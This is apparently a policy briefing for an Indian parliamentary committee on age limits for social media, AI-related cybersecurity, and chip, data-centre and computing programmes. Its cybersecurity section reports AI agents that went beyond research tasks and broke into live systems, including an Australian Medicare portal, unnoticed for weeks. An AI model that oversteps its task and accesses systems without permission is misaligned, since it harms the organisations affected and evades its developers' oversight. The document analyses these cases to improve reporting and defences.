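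Modi then praised Australia's social media ban for under-16s. In July, Krishnan said MeitY was consulting on similar limits but had not decided. Prokerala's *Centre in talks with stakeholders on social media curbs for kids* (2026) quotes him saying that parliamentary standing committees had also discussed the risks. A month later, a MeitY consultation with civil society groups concluded that a blanket ban would not work, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY consultation says blanket social media ban for children won’t be effective* (2026). The national child rights commission was drafting a code of conduct for platforms.

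The Supreme Court revived the idea on 28 September, this time with an age limit of 18. Webindia123's *SC asks Centre to frame statutory rules enforcing 18-year age limit* (2026) reports that the court asked the government to consider rules that reflect contract law, under which under-18s cannot make contracts on their own. The next day, Sakshi Post's *India May Restrict Social Media Access for Under-18s* (2026) described a government plan to stop under-18s from opening accounts "independently". But in November the Malayalam newspaper Siraj reported that the government would not impose an age limit on teenagers and preferred self-regulation.

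The table shows what each approach would mean for two teenagers.

| Approach | Aged 15 | Aged 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Most platforms' present rules | May open an account | May open an account |
| Karnataka's ban, once in force | No account | May open an account |
| Rule based on contract law | Needs an adult | Needs an adult |
| Self-regulation | Depends on the platform | Depends on the platform |

The Supreme Court's suggestion is a rule about parental consent, although the higher age makes it sound stricter than Karnataka's ban. A 15-year-old with willing parents could keep using Instagram, while a 17-year-old whose parents disapprove could lose access to news, friends and political debate. Many of the students who protested in July were not much older than 17.

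Any firm limit would also require platforms to check the age of every user, including adults, to identify the children. That could mean collecting identity documents or face scans from hundreds of millions of people. The committee should ask how a platform would check ages without keeping such records, and what would happen to a child who shares a parent's phone.

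## What will the committee examine in cybersecurity?

The committee has listed cybersecurity as a subject but has not announced any questions about it. The most pressing new issue is in a "critical" advisory that the cybersecurity agency CERT-In issued on 15 October 2026. CERT-In disclosed that AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks on their own, had entered the live systems of Indian organisations while AI companies were testing the agents. An Indian organisation must report such an incident to CERT-In within six hours of noticing it. It is unclear whether the company that built the agent must also report it.

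### Two kinds of intrusion

The advisory, on CERT-In's *Advisories* page, describes two kinds of incident. In the first, AI companies had given agents research and evaluation tasks on the internet, and the agents went beyond those tasks and read business records at Indian organisations, including personal data and confidential material. The AI companies discovered this in internal reviews and told CERT-In voluntarily. None of the affected organisations had noticed. The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026), a Reuters report, calls the advisory India's first official account of such incidents. CERT-In did not name the AI companies or the organisations.

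In the second kind, criminals used freely available AI tools to break into Indian organisations for money. CERT-In found that these tools cut the time between first entry and final damage from days to a few hours. Victims that did not fully clean up their systems suffered another, larger attack within days.

CERT-In had already warned in an advisory of 26 April that advanced AI could find weaknesses in widely used software and carry out multi-stage attacks with little human help, according to Outlook Business' *AI Cyber Risks Surge*.

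CERT-In described the weaknesses as "conventional". Organisations had left passwords or access keys where outsiders could find them, or had given cloud accounts more access than they needed. A patient human intruder could have exploited the same weaknesses. It is mildly reassuring that organisations already know how to fix them, but many had failed to do so before AI agents made the search much faster.

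### What CERT-In advises

Kanchwala (2026), in *AI Agents Have Accessed Indian Firms’ Systems & Sensitive Data Without Permission*, summarises the recommendations. CERT-In asked AI developers to:

- keep test environments separate from live systems and restrict their network access
- use fake credentials in tests
- give each agent run its own short-lived identity
- keep logs that nobody can secretly alter
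- promptly notify CERT-In and any organisation whose systems an agent enters

The separate identities would let a developer trace an intrusion to a particular run, and the agent's access would expire when the run ended. Businesses should search their code and settings for exposed credentials, replace any they find and limit access to cloud systems. An organisation that confirms an intrusion should treat its systems as compromised until a forensic check clears them.

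Security experts told Aryan (2026), in *Why India's Cyber Agency Is Worried About AI Agents*, that a person should also oversee any consequential or irreversible task. That could stop an agent from deleting a database. In the cases that the AI companies disclosed, CERT-In mentions only that the agents read records. Oversight might not have helped there, since a developer could easily class reading as harmless. Limiting what an agent can access is a better defence in such cases.

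None of this advice is binding, and neither is the 38-page blueprint on AI-assisted attacks that CERT-In (2026) published in May. The law firm JSA (2026) describes the blueprint as a programme of governance, defensive controls and continuous monitoring. A large bank can probably manage such a programme, but a company with one IT employee would do better to start with the 15 basic controls that CERT-In has published for small businesses.

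### The six-hour rule

Besides issuing advisories, CERT-In can demand information and give binding directions under Section 70B of the IT Act, which makes it the national agency for responding to cyber incidents. Anyone who disobeys can face up to a year in prison, a fine of up to ₹1 crore (₹10 million), or both, though only an officer authorised by CERT-In can bring the complaint to court. According to the Press Information Bureau, CERT-In's routine work includes sharing threat information, running cybersecurity drills and coordinating the response to major incidents.

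On 28 April 2022, CERT-In used these powers to order service providers, intermediaries, data centres, companies and government bodies to report cyber incidents within six hours. Reportable incidents include data breaches and unauthorised access to IT systems. The six hours start when an organisation notices the incident or hears about it from someone else. The first report can be incomplete. Organisations must also keep system logs for 180 days so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

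CERT-In does not appear to publish figures on how many organisations meet the deadline. The October advisory suggests that such figures would miss much of the problem. The affected organisations did not notice the intrusions, so the six hours they had to report did not begin until someone told them. CERT-In could therefore be unaware of most intrusions even if every organisation reported on time.

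An attack can now take only a few hours, so the damage may be complete by the time a victim notices and reports it. In that case, the reporting rule mainly helps other organisations with the same weakness, provided CERT-In warns them quickly.

### How much has AI added to the attacks?

CERT-In counted about 20.4 lakh (2.04 million) incidents in 2024, up from about 15.9 lakh in 2023. In earlier years, most of the incidents it counted were vulnerable services and network scans, so these totals are not counts of break-ins. CERT-In does not seem to have published a count of AI-assisted attacks for 2025-26. The 2025 cybercrime complaints are a separate measure.

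Pereira (2026) writes in *Black October Gets Worse* that smaller Indian lenders reportedly lost ₹300 crore to cyberattacks in two months. That is a large amount for small institutions and the closest thing to a recent Indian figure, but Pereira does not show how much of it involved AI.

Foreign agencies have provided clearer evidence of a rise:

| Country | Agency | What it reported in autumn 2026 |
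|---|---|---|
| Britain | National Cyber Security Centre | A "marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI tools |
| Japan | Privacy regulator | 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in spring |
| United States | FBI | AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October |

The Japanese daily rate was more than seven times the spring rate. Some of those breaches may not have involved AI, and some of the increase may come from organisations looking harder for breaches. But India has no comparable monthly series, so the committee cannot tell whether the country is seeing a similar increase. The British agency agreed with CERT-In on the remedy, saying that good ordinary security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

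### The Medicare breach under Indian law

A case in Australia shows where India's reporting duties might fail. In June 2026, OpenAI researchers asked an internal agent to look into public spending on medicine. The agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence that it had obtained personal information (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

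*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Williams, 2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The table applies India's six-hour rule to those dates, as if an Indian government agency ran the portal.

| Date | What happened in Australia | Duty if the portal were Indian |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and nobody notices | None yet |
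| By 12 August | OpenAI records the incident internally | OpenAI reports to CERT-In within six hours, if the rule covers it |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | The agency reports by 8:42 am, if receiving the email counts as notice |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Staff find the email in a daily check | The agency reports by 8:12 pm, if reading the email counts as notice |
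| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness, and the national cyber centre receives a report | The report is more than three days late, counting from when staff found the email |

The agency might argue that an unverified tip is not yet an incident, so its six hours to report began only on 15 September. This argument is weak because the first report can be incomplete and an email from OpenAI's security team is not an ordinary tip. If the government had designated the portal as critical infrastructure, the agency would also have had to inform NCIIPC, the body that protects such systems.

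OpenAI's duty to report is much less certain. The 2022 directions apply to companies in general and do not limit the duty to incidents on a company's own systems. CERT-In's guidance extends them to foreign companies that serve users in India, as OpenAI does. However, CERT-In seems to have written the directions with victims in mind, and an internal research agent is not a service for Indian users. The October advisory also suggests that there is no duty. In it, CERT-In called the AI companies' disclosures "voluntary" and asked developers to notify it "promptly", which would make little sense if the directions already required them to report within six hours.

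Even if the six-hour rule covered OpenAI, it would have required the company to report to CERT-In, not to the agency that ran the portal. The data protection law would not close that gap, because its duty to report breaches falls on whoever is responsible for the personal data, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its agent accessed any. From about May 2027, that law will require an organisation that holds personal data to tell the people affected and the Data Protection Board about a breach without delay, and to send the board more detail within 72 hours.

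Indian criminal law also fits the case poorly. Under section 66 of the IT Act, unauthorised access is a crime only if someone acts dishonestly or fraudulently, which would be hard to prove against researchers who had asked for a study of medical spending. The portal's owner could seek compensation under section 43, which does not require dishonesty, but a court would first have to decide whether the developer is responsible for access that its agent gained without being asked to.

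### Would a deadline for developers help?

A six-hour reporting deadline would have cut at most 29 days from the 83 between the breach and OpenAI's email. The other 54 days passed before the company had recorded the incident, which it found in a retrospective review of "billions" of agent runs. India would therefore need to require developers to monitor agents with internet access while they are running, as well as to report incidents by a deadline. Without the monitoring requirement, a company could delay the deadline by not looking for incidents.

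Six hours may also be too short for a developer to work out whose system its agent entered. But the developer could send CERT-In a brief notice and add the details later, as victims already can. The promise in the AI Governance Guidelines not to penalise reporting would matter, since the Indian cases became known only because AI companies searched their own records and disclosed them.

Australia has moved further in this direction. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that on 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The review also raised options for an offence of failing to prevent harm. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds that developers would have to assess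 risks, strengthen security and report incidents to officials. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

Faster reporting by OpenAI would not have fixed the delays inside the Australian government. After the email arrived, the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute. India could face similar delays because several bodies share responsibility for cybersecurity. CERT-In works under MeitY, but according to the Carnegie Endowment, the National Security Council Secretariat now provides overall coordination and strategic direction. The Home Ministry has reportedly sought control of CERT-In in the past.

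### What could a parliamentary review establish?

Much of the detailed evidence will stay secret. The government exempted CERT-In from most of the Right to Information Act in 2023, so journalists and researchers cannot easily obtain its records. The government can also withhold documents from the committee on grounds of state security. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a public list of organisations that have not yet fixed their systems would help attackers.

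However, the committee could learn a great deal without knowing how any intruder got in. It could ask MeitY and CERT-In:

- how many incident reports arrive within six hours, and how many arrive late
- how often CERT-In has taken anyone to court for failing to report
- how many AI companies have disclosed intrusions in India, and how long each waited after discovering them
- whether the 2022 directions bind a foreign AI developer
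- who reads each ministry's security inbox at night and at weekends

The fourth question matters most for AI and involves no secrets. If MeitY answers yes, CERT-In can immediately remind developers of their duty. If it answers no, the committee can recommend amending the directions, which would not need a new Act.

The committee can take more sensitive evidence in its private hearings. AI companies could name the affected organisations to members, and the committee could publish only dates and totals. Witnesses can ask for their evidence to stay confidential under Direction 58 of the Speaker's instructions. Other members of Parliament may still be allowed to see it, however, so a company that fears a leak might say less.

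Australia shows how much a government can safely release. The government tabled almost 100 pages of correspondence after a request from one senator, Fatima Payman. The correspondence shows who knew what and when, and a committee of non-specialists can judge that kind of evidence. The official review by the prime minister's department, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, has chapters on reporting obligations and on how agencies share information.

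Members are less able to judge whether a company's systems are now secure or whether an AI developer's monitoring works. They would need help from independent engineers, and the committee's AI inquiry heard from none. They could still test the reporting system by asking CERT-In to send a harmless notice to the public security inboxes of 20 government bodies late on a Friday, then tell the committee how many hours each took to respond.

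## Why are chips, data centres and computing on the same list?

Chips, data centres and computing are on the list mainly because Parliament's committees divide their work by ministry, and MeitY is responsible for most of these subjects. They also matter to AI safety because developers train AI models on specialised chips in data centres, which gives whoever controls the chips some control over the models. MeitY promotes this industry and writes many of its rules.

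The committee cannot cover all of these subjects. The environment ministry writes the e-waste rules, and the Department of Science and Technology leads the quantum programme. A different parliamentary committee examines both bodies. Other ministries are responsible for electricity and water.

### Chip plants

A fabrication plant, or *fab*, prints circuits onto thin discs of silicon or a similar material. A packaging plant then cuts the discs into chips, puts each one in a casing with electrical connections, and tests it. India has made much more progress with packaging than with fabrication.

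In December 2021, the government committed ₹76,000 crore to a chip programme run by the India Semiconductor Mission, a body under MeitY. PMIndia's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0*, a government statement from July 2026, lists 12 approved plants with a total investment of over ₹1.64 lakh crore (about $20 billion). Nine are packaging plants, one is a silicon fab, and two will use other materials.

Five of the 12 had started commercial production by September 2026. The first three were Micron in February, Kaynes in March and CG Power in July, according to Outlook Business' *Vaishnaw traces India's path from chip imports to fab manufacturing*. CDIL and Suchi Semicon followed on 17 September, according to Kumar's *PM Modi inaugurates commercial production at CDIL, Suchi Semicon units* (2026). The Sentinel's *PM Modi Likely to Inaugurate Jagiroad Semiconductor Plant in December* (2026) reports that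 a plant in Assam had begun pilot production by early October and was due to open in December or January.

All five working plants do packaging, so "India-made chips" mostly means chips finished in India after their circuits are printed abroad. Tata Electronics is building the silicon fab with Powerchip of Taiwan, and it is due to open in 2028.

That fab will not make advanced AI processors either. Chipmakers label their processes in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer ones. India's programme has started with 28 to 110 nanometres, while the leading AI chips use about 5 or below. The Press Information Bureau forecasts that by 2029 India will be able to make the chips for 70-75% of domestic applications. India could do so without making the chips used to train large AI models, because the older processes suit cars, appliances and telecoms equipment.

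In July 2026 the cabinet approved a second phase, Semicon 2.0, with ₹1,27,500 crore (₹1.275 trillion). It covers chip design, manufacturing equipment, research and training as well as plants. The India Semiconductor Mission opened the application website on 6 November, so the second phase has barely started.

### Money committed and money spent

MeitY has spent much less on chips and AI than its budgets allowed. The table's chip figures are from ThePrint, and its IndiaAI Mission figures are from Business Standard (2026). Both sets of figures come from the committee's examination of the ministry's budget, so the 2025-26 spending may leave out the last weeks of that year.

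| Programme | Year | Budget (₹ crore) | Spent (₹ crore) | Share spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2024-25 | 3,816 | 638 | 17% |
| Chips | 2025-26 | 4,300 | 2,885 | 67% |
| IndiaAI Mission | 2024-25 | 173 | 19.2 | 11% |
| IndiaAI Mission | 2025-26 | 800 | 257 | 32% |

MeitY told the committee that it pays chip companies only after they sign funding agreements, and then only as they spend their own money. Suppose a company plans to buy ₹200 crore of machines and the government has agreed to cover half. MeitY pays its ₹100 crore as the company makes the purchases, and pays nothing if the company postpones them.

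This is a sensible way to protect public money, and it makes low spending less worrying than it looks, but it doesn't explain why the ministry overestimated its spending two years in a row. For 2026-27, MeitY asked for ₹13,000 crore for chips and received ₹8,000 crore, still nearly three times what it spent the year before.

The IndiaAI Mission has a weaker record. It spent about ₹276 crore in two years, less than 3% of its five-year budget, and the finance ministry halved its next annual allocation to ₹1,000 crore.

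### Does India have enough AI processors?

The IndiaAI Mission's first target was 10,000 GPUs. MeitY later reported about 18,000 to the committee, and by March 2026 the figure was 38,231. The Hitavada's *India approved 12 chip manufacturing projects* (2026) cites an official June factsheet that lists more than 45,000. Private companies own these GPUs, and the mission subsidises approved users.

The mission has therefore far exceeded its supply target, but approved use is low by comparison. By August 2026, it had approved 93.18 lakh (9.3 million) GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). All 45,000 GPUs running day and night would provide that many hours in less than nine days.

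The total may leave out the start-ups that train foundation models, which can need thousands of GPUs for months, so the chips are not necessarily idle. But Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that the companies supplying the GPUs are likely to offer capacity to customers abroad. They may get better prices there, or too few Indian users may be asking for the GPUs.

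The committee concluded in March 2026 that India lacks computing power. Before it recommends buying more, it should find out how many GPU hours people have used and how many applications the mission has refused. If researchers are waiting months while GPUs sit unused, faster approvals would help them more than another 10,000 chips.

### Data centres, electricity and water

Engineers measure a data centre's capacity by the electricity it can draw. India's total was 1.57 gigawatts (GW) in August 2026, up from 0.375 GW in 2020, according to Prokerala's *India's data centre capacity likely to touch 8 GW by 2030* (2026). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The government expects nearly 8 GW by 2030, with about $70 billion of investment under way and another $90 billion announced.

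The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects 12 GW by 2030, but it also starts from a higher figure, 2.2 GW in 2025, so it probably counts capacity differently. IANS's *India Data Centre Capacity to Hit 12 GW by 2030* (2026) reports the firm's estimate that 275 megawatts of the 2025 capacity, or one-eighth, was for AI. Most of the industry still does other work, such as storing payment records, which the central bank requires companies to keep in India.

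Official forecasts of the electricity that data centres will need in 2031-32 have tripled in about 18 months. In February 2025, the power ministry estimated 5.64 GW in a written answer to the Rajya Sabha (2025). The estimate had risen to 13.56 GW by March 2026, according to FinTech BizNews' *Data Centre Capacity Up 4 Times At 1500 MW*, and to 17 GW by that autumn. The first estimate covered only new data centres, but that explains little of the increase, because existing ones had a computing load of less than 1 GW. A forecast may be out of date before the power lines planned around it are finished.

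Water is mainly a local problem. *Cooling water demand in India's data centres to surge 139% by 2030* (Das, 2026) describes a December 2026 study by TERI, an Indian research institute, and Grundfos, which sells water technology. They estimate that cooling will take 358 billion litres a year by 2030, up from 150 billion in 2026. At India's planning standard of 135 litres per person per day, the 2030 amount would supply about 7 million city residents. That is a small share of India's population, but a large number if the data centres cluster around a few dry cities.

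Cooling a data centre with dry air uses less water but more electricity than cooling it by evaporating water. A company that reports only its energy efficiency could therefore look environmentally responsible while depleting the local water supply.

Hyderabad has limited water and no spare power capacity, according to The Pioneer's *Hyderabad's 1-GW data centre raises concerns over power and water use* (2026), yet it is due to get a data centre equal to almost two-thirds of India's present data-centre capacity. Donthi Narasimha Reddy, a public policy expert, has petitioned the central government to create a separate category of environmental assessment for such sites.

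No binding national policy governs these choices. Systemiq's *Scaling India's Data Centre Ecosystem* (2026) notes that states have led with their own policies, while the central government has offered tax and financing advantages. MeitY says the government does not subsidise data centre construction, according to NBM&CW's *India's Data Centre Capacity Grows Fourfold to 1,575 MW*. But the government also provides public support through the tax system. The 2026 budget gave foreign cloud companies a tax exemption until 2047 when they serve customers worldwide from Indian data centres, according to CRN Asia's *India's data centre capacity crosses 1.5 GW as metro hubs drive growth*.

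### Supercomputers, quantum computers and e-waste

MeitY and the Department of Science and Technology jointly run the National Supercomputing Mission. It had installed 40 machines with a combined capacity of 68 petaflops by September 2026, according to Prokerala's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026). One petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second. Scientists use the machines to forecast floods, predict crop yields and search for new drugs. The mission is well behind its original 2015 plan, which called for more than 70 machines within seven years.

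The IndiaAI Mission has ordered one AI system rated at 1.1 exaflops, or 1,100 petaflops. That rating is 16 times the combined capacity of all 40 supercomputers. The real difference is probably smaller, because manufacturers usually rate AI systems on less precise calculations than weather models need.

Quantum computing is at a much earlier stage. A quantum computer uses *qubits*, which can represent combinations of 0 and 1, and a large enough one could break much of today's encryption. The government approved the National Quantum Mission in April 2023, with about ₹6,000 crore until 2030-31, and aims to build machines with 50 to 1,000 qubits. QpiAI, a Bengaluru start-up that the mission supports, announced a 25-qubit computer in April 2025, which is a reasonable start but far too small to threaten encryption.

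E-waste is all this equipment once it wears out or becomes obsolete. Under rules that took effect in April 2023, producers must arrange for recyclers to process 70% by weight of the equipment that reaches the end of its expected life in 2026-27, and 80% from the following year. Data centres may replace AI chips after a few years because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, so the committee could ask operators where their old servers go.

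### Would domestic computing give India more control over AI?

The government's main argument for these programmes is self-reliance. Jitin Prasada, the junior minister, describes the IndiaAI Mission as building a "sovereign AI ecosystem", according to News Arena's *India's data centre capacity up four times as AI demand surges* (2026).

Domestic computing could also help with safety. The IndiaAI Mission could make safety tests a condition of its subsidies and track how many GPUs a start-up uses and for how long. MeitY has no comparable power over a company that trains a model in California. The mission could also reserve GPUs for universities that test models, since testing usually needs much less computing than training.

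Some Indian models are already large enough for this to matter. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that the mission supports Sarvam AI, which has developed a 105-billion-parameter model.

India would still depend on other countries. Business Standard lists the suppliers of the mission's processors as Nvidia, Intel, AMD, AWS and Google, all American companies. If the United States restricted exports, India could keep using the GPUs it has but might not get the next generation. The chip plants also depend on foreign partners. *India's chip push* (Firoz, 2026) names Micron, Powerchip, Renesas and Foxconn among them.

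The mission is also modest in scale. Its 45,000 GPUs are of several types and belong to more than a dozen companies, while the American company xAI had about 200,000 in a single cluster in 2025. India is therefore unlikely to train the most capable models soon, and most people in the country will probably keep using foreign ones.

For now, the reply is stronger than the argument. Domestic computing gives India real influence over the models it helps to pay for, but those models are neither the most powerful nor the most widely used. Foreign data centres add a little influence, because Indian courts can enforce orders against a company with buildings and staff in Hyderabad. But if India required safety tests before a company could run a model there, the company might choose Malaysia instead, and the government has just offered a long tax exemption to keep companies from going elsewhere.

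### Is MeitY's double role a conflict?

The ministry's secretary, S. Krishnan, worked on both AI regulation and chip promotion in July 2026. Early that month, he said the time had probably come for a separate AI law. On 30 July, he promoted Semicon 2.0 at an industry conference and called 2026 a "landmark year" for chips, according to ANI's *ISM 2.0 Marks 'Landmark Year' for India's Semiconductor Push* (2026).

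One argument for keeping the roles together is that officials who buy GPUs and fund models learn how the technology works, which helps them write rules that companies can follow. Britain's AI Security Institute is similarly part of the department that promotes the technology industry. The central bank and other Indian regulators also keep their own powers, and MeitY does not decide how much water a data centre may pump.

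MeitY has also confronted large companies, threatening X with the loss of safe harbour over Grok and asking WhatsApp to delay a feature. These cases are weak evidence of how it would treat an Indian company it has funded, because both platforms are foreign and their success is not a test of MeitY's own programmes.

MeitY's quick retreat from its March 2024 permission rule and the IndiaAI Mission's small safety budget are better evidence for the critics. Neither proves that MeitY put promotion first, since the permission rule was badly designed and a young programme may reasonably start with computing. Still, Srinivas Padmanabhuni's proposed independent regulator would remove oversight of high-risk and frontier AI from MeitY.

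The conflict is most serious for the foundation models that the mission supports, because the mission can take shares in the start-ups that build them as well as pay for their computing. Suppose a test shows, two weeks before a minister is due to launch one of these models, that it gives detailed instructions for attacking a power grid. MeitY would have to delay a national achievement by a company in which the government may own shares, or accept the company's promise to fix the problem later. Officials could make the right decision, but the public would have little reason to trust a decision to go ahead.

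India has separated such roles before in telecoms, which the committee also covers. In 1997, Parliament created the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India while the telecoms department was still running phone services. A full AI regulator would take years to set up and might duplicate the work of the central bank and other bodies. For the models that MeitY funds, it would be enough at first for evaluators outside the ministry to run the safety tests and publish the results, so that officials could not quietly ignore a failure.
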